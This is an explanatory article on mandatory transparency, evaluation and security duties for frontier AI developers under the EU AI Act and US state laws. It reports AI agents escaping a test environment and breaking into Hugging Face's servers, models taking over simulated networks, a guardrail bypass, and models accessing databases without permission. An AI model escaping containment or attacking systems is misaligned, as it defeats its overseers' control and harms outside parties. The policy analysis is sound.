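# Mandatory transparency, evaluation and security requirements for powerful AI models

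## Models, systems and three kinds of requirement

Mandatory transparency, evaluation and security requirements are legal duties on the companies that train the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models. They require a company to publish how it manages severe risks, test its models for dangerous capabilities, report serious incidents to a public authority and protect the finished model from theft. The European Union included such duties in its AI Act, adopted in 2024. California, New York and Illinois passed their own laws between September 2025 and July 2026. The US Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by September 2026, according to *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026), a briefing on the three state laws by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The duties fall on the few companies that train the largest models, while many others build products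 on those models.

### From model to system

A foundation model is a large neural network that a developer trains on a broad body of data and that people can adapt to many tasks. The language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT are the best-known kind. Their training usually starts with a simple exercise, described in *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023). The model is given a stretch of text and predicts the next token, which is a word or part of one. An algorithm then adjusts the numbers inside the network to make the right answer slightly more likely, and repeats this over an enormous quantity of text.

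Those numbers are the model's weights. When training ends, they form a very large file that contains everything the model has learned. Someone who copies the file can run the model on their own machines, without the developer's filters and account checks, and can train it further until it stops refusing harmful requests. In their summary of the 2023 paper, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager expected training the most advanced models to cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more in computing alone. Running a finished model costs far less, so many more people could misuse one than could make one.

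An AI system combines a model's weights with the software needed to use them. That software can be as simple as a user interface, which the European Commission's guidance on the AI Act counts as a system component. It often also includes written instructions, filters on inputs and outputs, and tools that let the model search a database or send an email.

A company of a dozen people might sell hospitals an assistant for booking appointments without ever having trained a model. It rents one from a large developer over the internet and pays by the amount of text processed. When a patient types that she needs to move her knee scan to a morning next week, the company's software combines her message with its standing instructions (offer only free slots, give no medical advice, fetch a receptionist if anyone mentions chest pain) and a list of tools the model may call, then sends it all to the developer's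 servers. The model returns a request to search the calendar. The company's software runs the search and sends back the result, and the model generates a reply offering Tuesday at nine. The patient agrees, and the software writes the booking into the hospital's records. The model produces only text throughout, and the company's software reads and changes the calendar.

Neither company can see the whole of this. The developer holds the weights and knows how it trained them, but it sees the hospital only as one stream of requests among millions. The booking company knows the hospital and its calendar but cannot inspect the model. EU law calls a firm in the booking company's position a "downstream provider". CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, a law firm's guide to the Act, notes that the provider of the model and the provider of the system can be different companies, with duties at both levels.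 A developer can also provide the system itself, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT.

The legal meanings of "model" and "system" are less settled than the example suggests. California's statute, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), defines an "artificial intelligence model" as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs. The EU's AI Act defines an "AI system" in nearly the same way, as reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 3*.

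### Disclosure, evaluation and security

A disclosure duty requires the developer to tell the public or the government something it could otherwise keep to itself. For example, SB 53, archived online in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires a developer to publish a transparency report on its website by the time it releases a new frontier model. The state laws define a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The report must give the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them, and the largest developers must also summarize how they assessed the model for catastrophic risk and what they found. The booking company could use the report to check whether the developer intends the model for work in hospitals.

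An evaluation duty requires a developer to find out what its model can do. The AI Act imposes one on providers of general-purpose models (the Act's term for foundation models) with "systemic risk", a label for the most capable of them. The European Commission lists model evaluations among these providers' obligations, along with incident reports and adequate cybersecurity. An evaluation might test whether the model can break into a replica of a corporate network. California regulates evaluation less directly, by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework describing how they assess dangerous capabilities, and then to do what they described.

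Security duties protect the model's weights. Under SB 53, the same framework has to cover practices that keep unreleased weights safe from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties", which includes employees as well as foreign intelligence services. The statute sets no minimum level of protection, so a developer can comply with this part of the law by committing to weak protections and following through on them.

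None of these duties falls on the booking company. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* says the same of ordinary business users under the Illinois law, though it expects the law to affect them through contracts and purchasing checks. A hospital's lawyers may well ask the booking company how safe the underlying model is, and the company can offer little beyond what the developer has published.

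### Licensing, liability and rules on uses

Disclosure, evaluation and security duties do not amount to a licensing regime, under which a developer needs an authority's permission before it releases a model, much as a drug maker does before it sells a drug. Under SB 53 the developer publishes its report and can then release the model without any official's approval. A regulator who refused a licence would leave the booking company without its model, whereas after an alarming transparency report the company and its customers could still choose whether to use it. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues put licensing forward as one option among several, and the summary of their paper leaves open whether it would be warranted or feasible.

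Liability applies after something has gone wrong. A company that causes harm answers for it in court, usually by paying. In a current case, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over an incident in July, when the company's AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) escaped an isolated test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. According to the Associated Press article *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta calls OpenAI a public nuisance and wants a judge to order changes in its practices as well as make it give up the profits from them. OpenAI says he is singling it out over a challenge that every major laboratory has identified.

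The court will rule long after the break-in. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Bonta's office also complains that it cannot tell how far the problem extends because OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions. So a lawsuit can depend on the kind of information that disclosure duties exist to produce. Anderljung, Schuett and Trager also leave open whether liability should complement such duties or could replace them in some settings.

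Other rules apply to particular uses of AI, regardless of the model's size. Utah requires health professionals, among other regulated occupations, to tell people at the start of an interaction that they are dealing with generative AI, according to Mondaq's *Congress And State Lawmakers Are Racing To Keep Up With AI* (2026). Colorado's AI Act of 2024 took the same general approach to systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. A rule like Utah's could easily cover a clinic's booking assistant, whether it ran on the most powerful model in the world or a small one from three years ago. Frontier laws instead apply based on the model, however it is used.

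### What counts as catastrophic

The state laws are meant to reduce "catastrophic risk". SB 53 defines this as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's building, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage and losses, in a single incident. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count towards the $1 billion.

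Scale alone does not suffice. The incident must also involve the model doing one of these things:

- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or its user.

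The statute excludes risks from information that people could find in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, and risks from lawful activity of the federal government. It also excludes harm that a model causes "in combination with other software" if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

The booking assistant shows how narrow this is. Suppose it mixes up appointments for a year, and sixty patients are seriously harmed because their scans were late. Those harms aren't one incident, and the model did none of the listed things. Suppose instead that a fault in the company's own calendar code wipes the emergency rota and people die. The exclusion for other software fits that case closely. The conduct would match only if the model itself did something like attacking the hospital's network unsupervised, and even then the risk would have to be of harm above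 the thresholds.

July's break-in at Hugging Face is hard to classify under the same test. OpenAI says no human directed it, and it was plainly a cyberattack. Neither the Associated Press nor the Los Angeles Times reports any deaths, or damage anywhere near a billion dollars. But the definition concerns risk, which a developer can create even if no harm follows, so people could reasonably disagree about whether OpenAI's testing posed a catastrophic risk under the statute.

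Illinois uses the same measure as California, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The EU's "systemic risk" is broader and has no casualty or damage figures.

### From a 2023 paper to four laws

Much of the design goes back to *Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues at universities and policy institutes as well as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The paper argued that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse of deployed models, and that models can spread quickly. It proposed safety standards, registration and reporting to give regulators a view of development, and ways to enforce compliance. The EU was the first to put such requirements into law. Its duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025 (European Commission, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI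 Act*, 2024), and the Commission's powers to enforce them began on 2 August 2026.

California's first attempt, Senate Bill 1047, passed the legislature, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. The bill would have made developers of the largest models submit safety plans to the attorney general, who could hold them liable if models under their direct control caused harm or imminent threats to public safety (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). Developers would also have needed the ability to switch those models off. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller specialised models might prove as dangerous. He also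 objected that the bill did not consider where a system was used, and so applied stringent standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them.

He then convened an expert working group, which reported in June 2025, and SB 53 grew out of its recommendations. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the new bill "much narrower than its predecessor" and described its approach as very light-touch. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. SB 53 still selects models by the computation used to train them, regardless of where they are deployed, so both of his objections still applied. But it changed the burden on developers by dropping the shutdown requirement and replacing liability for harm with penalties of up to $1 million per violation for such things as failing to publish required documents, making false statements or breaking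 their own frameworks.

New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and Illinois with Senate Bill 315 on 6 July 2026. According to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, the Illinois law adds yearly independent audits, most of its duties start only in 2028, and OpenAI endorsed it. California has begun to reconsider what it dropped. In November 2026, a panel that Newsom had appointed recommended that state officials be able to order an emergency shutdown when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The legislature would have to act on the proposal.

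*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, describes the law as a bet that companies, which hold most of the expertise, can design their own precautions if they have to show their evidence and public bodies have the means to check it. One question is whether this reasoning justifies compelling companies by law, when several of them already published safety frameworks voluntarily. Another, which follows from Newsom's complaint about basic functions, is whether duties on the developer alone still fit a case like that of the patient with the knee scan. Those duties attach to the model, but she is dealing with a model, a set of instructions, a calendar tool and a hospital database, which three different organisations control.

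## The argument for making the requirements mandatory

Several developers already publish safety frameworks by choice, so a law that compels them needs a justification. The usual one combines five claims, most of which run through the work of Anderljung and colleagues and of the California working group whose report preceded SB 53:

1. Some models can contribute to severe harm to people who neither built nor bought them.
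2. Developers know far more about that danger than anyone else.
3. Left alone, developers disclose too little and hold back too little, and competition can push them to withdraw what they have promised.
4. Waiting for proof is costly, and the duties themselves produce the missing evidence.
5. The duties cost little compared with the harm they might prevent.

Some critics of this argument reject its third or fifth claim and would leave the matter to companies and the courts. Others are so convinced of the first claim that they consider published documents too weak a response, and want a government to approve each model before its release.

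### Severe harm to outsiders

A developer that doesn't bear the full cost of an attack carried out with its model has too little commercial reason to prevent it. Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a deal an externality. If a scheduling product keeps losing appointments, the hospital that bought it can complain, sue or switch supplier. But if a stranger uses a model to break into the hospital's network, the harm reaches patients who had no contract with the developer and were never asked whether they accepted the risk.

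Whether current models can do such damage is a matter of evidence, and the evidence is better for cyberattacks than for biological weapons.

The UK government's AI Security Institute built a simulated company network, "The Last Ones", which an attacker can take over completely in 32 steps. The institute estimates that this would take a human about 20 hours. Its April 2026 report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, found that Claude Mythos Preview, from the US developer Anthropic, was the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The model averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model. In May, the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint, a later saved version of the same model, succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer checkpoint also completed a second simulation in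 3 of 10 attempts, which no earlier model had done.

The institute made the attack easier than it would often be in practice. The model started with access to the network, nobody was defending the network, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concludes that Mythos Preview can at least attack small, weakly defended networks once it has a way in, but says it cannot tell how the model would do against good defences. Many small clinics probably have weakly defended networks, and the July break-in at Hugging Face involved a real company's servers.

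The best evidence for biology is a randomized trial whose main result was negative. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, who spent eight weeks in the summer of 2025 attempting tasks that model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals, a stocked laboratory and safety training, but no instructions for the experiments. One group could use the internet but not AI tools. The other could use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the developers' safety classifiers turned off. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%).

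So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. When they pooled the results of all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. This range makes a tenfold boost from mid-2025 models very unlikely but is compatible with anything from a slight hindrance to more than a doubling. People with models also tended to get further through the procedures before they failed. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

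One explanation is that laboratory work depends on manual skill that people can't pick up from text. Another is that the models often gave wrong advice, such as recommending the wrong DNA fragments. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found this when they analysed the participants' transcripts in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, written for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the think tank RAND. They also found that models from 2026 were more accurate. If they are right, developers are already removing part of the barrier, though more accurate advice doesn't mean that a novice would succeed in the lab.

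Tests on a computer give much more alarming results. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites a study in which novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate on biosecurity tasks as novices with only the internet. On a test of virology troubleshooting, leading experts averaged 22%, novices with a model 28%, and the latest models on their own between 55% and 61%, according to the Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The models may not have been the same throughout, but the gap suggests that novices miss much of the help a model could give. They may not always miss so much, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their trial as an estimate of the worst case.

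### Marginal risk

The trial had a group without models because the researchers could not have worked out what the models contributed from a success rate alone. That contribution is the marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people could already do without it. Restricting a model does not protect anyone if an attacker could get just as far with a search engine. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), from Newsom's working group, urges policymakers to put marginal risk at the centre of their reasoning.

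This is also the best objection to the first claim. Criminals broke into hospital networks long before language models existed, and much of what a model can say about viruses is in textbooks. The AI Security Institute's simulation had no comparison group, so it measured what Mythos Preview could do by itself, not how many more attacks would succeed because the model exists.

A partial reply is that models could make familiar kinds of attack more frequent. Twenty hours of an expert's time is expensive, and there are few such experts. If a model can do the same work, someone with no training can have it try the attack ten times and needs only one attempt to succeed. The added risk then comes from the larger number of people who can attack. Defenders can use the same ability to find holes in their own networks first, so the net effect is uncertain.

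The baseline also changes as companies release new models. Once one company has released a model that can take over a weak network, its rivals can each say that their own models add no further risk. SB 53 partly rules out that defence, because its exclusion for publicly available information doesn't cover what people could get from a competitor's model.

Judging by the evidence from 2026, the first claim is true for weakly defended computer networks. For biological weapons, it depends on test scores and projections from them. But developers took these seriously enough to tighten their safeguards in 2025, when they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training make such weapons.

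### What developers know

A developer knows how it trained a model, what its internal tests found and how well it guards the weights, while outsiders mostly know what the company chooses to publish. Bommasani and colleagues cite the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 major developers on how much they disclosed. The average score was 47% for information about risks and 31% for what developers did to reduce them. This information asymmetry weakens the usual pressures on a company. Customers can't pay extra for a safer model if they can't tell which one is safer, and legislators can't tell which precautions are missing.

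But developers often know too little about their own models. Capabilities can appear unexpectedly, as Anderljung and colleagues warned in 2023, and a developer may see very little of what happens after release. Outsiders sometimes find problems first. In June 2026, another company discovered a way around the guardrails of Anthropic's model Fable 5 and alerted US officials, according to *Check Before Launch*, Sexton's 2026 memo for the think tank Third Way. Forcing a developer to publish what it knows won't help much if nobody knows what the model can do.

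The developer can run an unreleased model, with the filters off, as often as it likes, and others can do so only if it lets them. The AI Security Institute could test the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview because it had received access. This control over access is a reason to require developers to evaluate their models as well as disclose what they know. If a company had to publish everything it knew but did not have to test its models, it would have a good reason not to test them.

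The claim that developers know more is weaker for matters further from the model, which the booking company can see and the developer can't. Superior knowledge justifies putting duties on developers only for things they are better placed to find out.

### Promises under competition

Suppose a developer finds that its new model is unusually good at breaking into networks. Publishing the result tells rivals something about its methods, and may bring bad press and drive away customers. Most of the benefit goes to other people, such as administrators who now know to update their systems. So a company that weighs only its own interests will publish less than would be best for everyone. Holding the model back is even harder, because if a competitor releases something similar a month later, the company has lost sales and the public faces much the same danger.

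Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) proposed a law requiring the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and test summaries, rather than leaving disclosure voluntary, partly so that these disclosures "could not be withdrawn in the future as models become more powerful".

Seven months later, Anthropic also withdrew a promise, its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The pledge had been part of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, until a new version took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, which makes its restraint depend on what rivals do.

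It is weaker evidence for a disclosure law, however. Anthropic withdrew a pledge to pause, and the same rewrite relied heavily on risk documents that the company calls Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports. A law like SB 53 also would not prevent such a change, since a developer that finds its framework too demanding can write a less demanding one. A legislature would have to put the pause itself into the statute to make it permanent.

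Critics of the third claim point to how much companies already do voluntarily. Some commenters on a draft of the California report noted that AI developers publish safety reports, release model weights and organise outside testing, which tobacco and oil companies did not do. Anthropic's proposal lists Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft among the companies with frameworks like Anthropic's. If the largest developers publish these documents anyway, a law might add little except paperwork.

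A legal requirement matters most for developers that don't want to publish, and at times when publishing would hurt them. It can also penalize false statements. Anthropic proposed making it illegal for a developer to lie about its compliance with its own framework, so that existing whistleblower protections would cover an employee who exposed the lie. Without such a rule, someone who reports a broken promise may not be reporting a violation of any law.

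A rule that an industry leader asks for also invites suspicion. Large companies already have lawyers and compliance staff, so a fixed cost hurts smaller challengers more. Anthropic suggested exempting smaller developers, with possible cut-offs of around $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in yearly research or capital spending. That would protect a start-up, but not a challenger that has just grown past the cut-off. Some of Anderljung, Schuett and Trager's co-authors worked for AI developers, and they call readers' suspicion of this "healthy". They leave open how worried people should be about regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control its own regulator. Capture seems a smaller danger with a duty to publish than with a licence, because incumbents who help write a publication rule can make compliance expensive, while those who help write a licence test can keep a competitor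 out altogether.

### The evidence dilemma

The California working group faced what it called the "evidence dilemma", a term from an international scientific report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. A government that acts before the evidence is strong may impose measures that turn out to be useless or unnecessary. If it waits, a sudden jump in AI capabilities may leave it unprepared, and it may then be too late to act.

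There is little time to legislate because models' cyber capabilities are growing quickly. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that pace, task length would grow nearly sixfold in a year, which is how long passed between Newsom's veto of SB 1047 and his signing of SB 53.

Bommasani and colleagues recommend measures that produce evidence, such as published test results, access for outside researchers and incident reports. Requiring these measures has some value even if the danger turns out to be small, because people would learn this and could relax the rules. In November 2026 Singer, Ziosi and colleagues defended SB 53 on the same grounds. They added that risks which had been hypothetical a year earlier were now documented, since models had exploited previously unknown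 software flaws and accessed external databases without permission. The dilemma has therefore already become less acute for cyberattacks.

The California report supports the case for acting early with examples from history, and they are uneven.

The first is the internet. Its designers built it for a small community whose members trusted one another, and researchers were warning about weak security by the 1970s. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program meant to count the machines online. It spread out of control and compromised between 5% and 10% of them within a day. By the time the internet became commercial, its weaknesses were too deeply embedded to remove. The report puts the resulting losses at "millions of dollars annually" in one sentence and at 0.9% to 4.1% of GDP in the next, figures that differ by a factor of many thousands. It also acknowledges that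 the same open design made the internet so useful, which is a more serious difficulty for the argument. Nobody knows how much harm a strict security law in 1980 would have prevented, or how much useful development it would have prevented too.

Tobacco is a good analogy for the second claim but a poor one for the fourth. The companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, yet they paid for campaigns to make the public doubt it. A disclosure law would have exposed that. But smokers were already dying, and outside researchers had shown it by the 1950s; a 1954 study found a death rate 52% higher among smokers. Governments were slow to act on harm that scientists had measured, whereas with AI they have to decide about catastrophes that have not happened.

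The oil companies are a closer comparison, because the harm from their products lay mostly in the future. From the late 1960s the industry had research linking its products to a warming climate. ExxonMobil's scientists later predicted the warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, while the company told the public that the science was uncertain. Projections were enough to justify action. In Britain, the government-commissioned Stern Review estimated that doing nothing would cost at least 5% of GDP a year, against about 1% for cutting emissions. Nobody can make such an estimate for AI with comparable confidence. Climate scientists had a physical theory and decades of measurements to check it against, whereas the experts cited in the California report disagree over whether the worst AI risks are months or decades away.

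The working group says that it does not mean to attribute the motives of tobacco or oil companies to AI developers, and that no two cases match exactly. These caveats don't resolve an objection from some commenters on the draft, that the examples mostly show successful policies and leave out the failures. The report also discusses seat belts, pesticides and building codes, and in all three cases regulation worked and the industry survived. Premature regulation is half of the evidence dilemma, and a collection of examples that includes no case of it can't show how much harm it does. Together the examples make a good case for forcing companies to reveal what they know and having someone independent check it, but they give much less support to detailed early rules about how to build a model.

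### What the duties cost

Most of the published figures in this debate concern public money. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests frontier models, has a budget of $15 million a year. Sexton considers this far too small and wants at least $100 million. Incident reporting can cost much more if it covers enough companies. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that handling mandatory reports of cyber incidents would cost the US cybersecurity agency billions of dollars over ten years. That scheme covers a much wider group of organisations than a few AI developers.

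A developer's own costs include staff to run tests and write documents, lawyers to check the documents, better security, and sales lost if a release is delayed. Critics of SB 53 say that such burdens could hold back innovation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The effect of a requirement depends largely on what the developer would have done anyway. If a company already publishes a safety framework, legally requiring it to do so adds little to its costs but also little to public safety.

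A simple calculation shows how much a duty has to achieve to be worth its cost. Let *C* be the cost of the duty per year and *H* the harm it might prevent, both in dollars. If the duty lowers the yearly probability of that harm by an amount Δ*p*, it saves Δ*p* × *H* per year on average. It pays for itself if that saving is at least *C*:

Δ*p* ≥ *C* / *H*

Assume that a duty costs $20 million a year in total, and that the harm would be $1 billion. The first number is purely illustrative, and the second is the threshold for property damage in SB 53. Dividing one by the other gives 0.02, so the duty has to cut the yearly probability by 2 percentage points, for example from 5% to 3%. The result changes a great deal with the inputs:

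| Assumed yearly cost | Harm of $1 billion | Harm of $10 billion | Harm of $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 2 points | 0.2 points | 0.02 points |
| $100 million | 10 points | 1 point | 0.1 points |

Cutting the annual probability by two percentage points is a lot to expect from a transparency report. If the duty prevents one billion-dollar disaster in ten, it pays for itself only if the starting probability is at least 20% a year, or one such disaster every five years. If the harm is $100 billion, a starting probability of 0.2% a year is enough. The fifth claim is therefore easy to defend for someone who takes very large disasters seriously, but rather hard for someone who expects only harms near the statutory minimum.

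The calculation puts no value on lives. At an assumed $10 million each, fifty deaths would add $500 million to the harm, so a duty would need to reduce the risk by only about 1.3 percentage points, rather than 2, to justify its cost. The calculation also leaves out what people learn from the disclosures, which the working group considers the main benefit, and counts only one kind of disaster, though a duty might make several less likely. On the other side, it omits the value lost when useful products arrive late. Finally, it treats a certain cost of $20 million as equal to a 2% chance of losing $1 billion, although people who buy insurance routinely pay more than the average loss to avoid a ruinous one.

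The cost also rises if every state writes its own law, but this "patchwork" problem is less serious than the number of statutes suggests. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, finds that US state bills and international rules repeatedly include the same four measures for developers, one of which is a safety framework. It also finds that the more demanding state bills failed, while those closer to existing industry practice became law. A developer can probably use most of one safety framework in several states, but it can't meet Illinois's requirement for yearly audits with a document it wrote for California.

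A single federal law would remove the duplication, but its contents deserve close scrutiny because weak federal tobacco regulation overrode states that wanted stricter rules.

### Liability instead of duties

Some people would rather leave harms from AI to the courts. If developers had to pay for the harm their models cause, they would look for the cheapest effective precautions. No official would need to know in advance what those were, which is an advantage in a field where methods change every few months. Careful companies would also avoid the cost of repeatedly proving that they are careful.

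Liability works best for harms that are moderate in size and easy to trace. A company can't pay out more than it is worth, so the threat of a lawsuit stops growing once the damage would bankrupt the company, and catastrophic risks lie beyond that point. Victims also have to show what caused their losses. A hospital that loses its records to a cyberattack may never find out whether a model was involved, let alone which one.

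Courts are slow, too. Bommasani and colleagues call litigation "an inherently reactive and piecemeal process", and their examples support this. A court sentenced Morris to probation, a fine and community service, but that did not fix the flaws his program had exploited. The big American tobacco companies settled with the states in 1998, more than forty years after the early studies, and had to pay an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over the first 25 years. The lawsuits also forced the companies to release their internal research, but by then many people whom an earlier warning might have saved had died.

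The two approaches complement each other fairly well. A court can judge a developer's conduct against its published framework, and a company with a good record can use the framework in its own defence. Liability gives developers a reason to do more than a disclosure law requires. It therefore works better as a supplement to such a law than as a substitute for it, at least for the largest harms.

### Approval before release

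Others think the duties are far too weak. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California has no systematic way to check whether companies keep their commitments and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) describes what developers must provide as "disclosure of intentions". SB 1047 would have banned the release of some models, required audits and set up a regulatory board, but California rejected those provisions.

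Sexton goes further and wants an independent review of every frontier model before its release, with a ban on releasing any model that fails. He argues that the United States already checks cars, medicines and nuclear technology in advance, and that its government already blocks AI models, but without a set procedure. On 12 June 2026, after the report about Fable 5's guardrails, the government issued an export control order that in effect suspended access to the model worldwide. Officials later lifted the restrictions without explaining why. Sexton points out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities and received no such order. A developer could reasonably prefer a strict review with published rules to a sudden order.

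He acknowledges that a government review could be too slow, because new models appear every few months and the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines, can take years over a decision. In 2026 it approved a sunscreen ingredient that people in Europe and Asia had used for years. A government review would also give the White House a tool it could use against companies it disliked. Licensed private auditors might be quicker and more independent of politicians, but the developers would pay them.

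It is harder to say what the reviewers would base their decision on. Suppose an official had the first results for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The model could sometimes take over an undefended network, nobody knew how it would do against a defended one, and hospitals could use the same skills to find their own weak points. She could not decide from those results whether to block the release, but if she published them, network administrators could at least start preparing. Bommasani and colleagues describe current methods of evaluation as "nascent and ad hoc", and Sexton concedes that a finding of safety is an assessment rather than a scientific fact. Tests of that quality are good enough for a disclosure law but not for a licensing law.

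This doesn't settle the matter, because some mistakes are permanent. If a developer publishes the weights of a dangerous model, it can't recall them when evidence of the danger arrives a month later. Emergency powers are a compromise. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require licensed auditors to report an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, even during development. A Californian panel recommended a similar shutdown power in November. To use such a power, officials need convincing evidence about one model at one moment, which is easier to get than a reliable verdict on every model before release. But they can act only on a danger that someone has looked for and reported to them.

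## Deciding which models and companies are covered

A law that requires companies to look for danger must specify which companies it covers. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, keeps a database of more than 3,700 AI models. Most of them, such as programs that play a single game or label photographs, could not contribute to a catastrophe. Legislators need a trigger, a condition that brings a model or a company under the law. The main candidates are the amount of computation (or "compute") used to train the model, the capabilities it has shown, and the company's size or spending.

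A good trigger must be practical as well as pick out the dangerous cases. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions in SB 53 every year, starting by 1 January 2027. According to AGORA's copy of the statute, the department must weigh whether a company can tell before training starts if the law will apply to it, how complicated that is to determine, and whether anyone other than the developer can check the answer. Developers can predict their compute quite easily, which is largely why legislators chose it as a trigger, but outsiders struggle to verify the number.

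### Counting operations

For most language models, a rule of thumb gives the training compute:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are the model's weights. For each token of text, the computer multiplies a number by each weight and adds the result to a running total, which is two operations per weight. Calculating how to adjust the weights then takes about four more.

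Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

This is more than three times the EU's threshold of 10^25 but only a little over a third of the US state threshold of 10^26. The developer would have to train the same model on about 42 trillion tokens to reach the state threshold. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B is a real model of almost this size, and Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 3.8 × 10^25.

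The developer chooses both numbers in advance. Outsiders often know neither, and in those cases Epoch AI estimates compute from the model's test scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it already knew, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size would not put the model in the example over the state threshold, but it could easily do so for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI estimates at 6.4 × 10^25 operations.

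### What each line triggers

In the EU, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model's training passing 10^25 floating-point operations, or of learning that it will. The law presumes that such a model poses systemic risk, so the provider must evaluate it, report incidents and secure it. The provider can contest this presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold because of their capabilities, as Third Way notes. A provider that disagrees with a designation can ask for a reassessment, but only after six months and with new evidence.

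The three state laws have two levels of obligation. In California, anyone who trains, or starts to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer". It must publish the transparency report, make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and report serious safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. Only a "large frontier developer" must produce the safety framework and the risk summaries. It must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. In Illinois, only large developers will need the yearly audit.

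A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue, from any source, in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share an owner with it. So a laboratory with $40 million in sales is large if a car maker with $90 billion in sales controls it. An earlier version of SB 53 set the threshold at $100 million, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025).

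Money from investors doesn't count as revenue. A start-up that has raised $3 billion and sold nothing has only the lighter duties, even if it has trained the world's most powerful model. It becomes a large developer only in the year after its sales pass $500 million. The legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening "smaller companies behind the frontier", but the revenue threshold can also spare a company at the frontier from the heavier duties.

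### A weakening proxy

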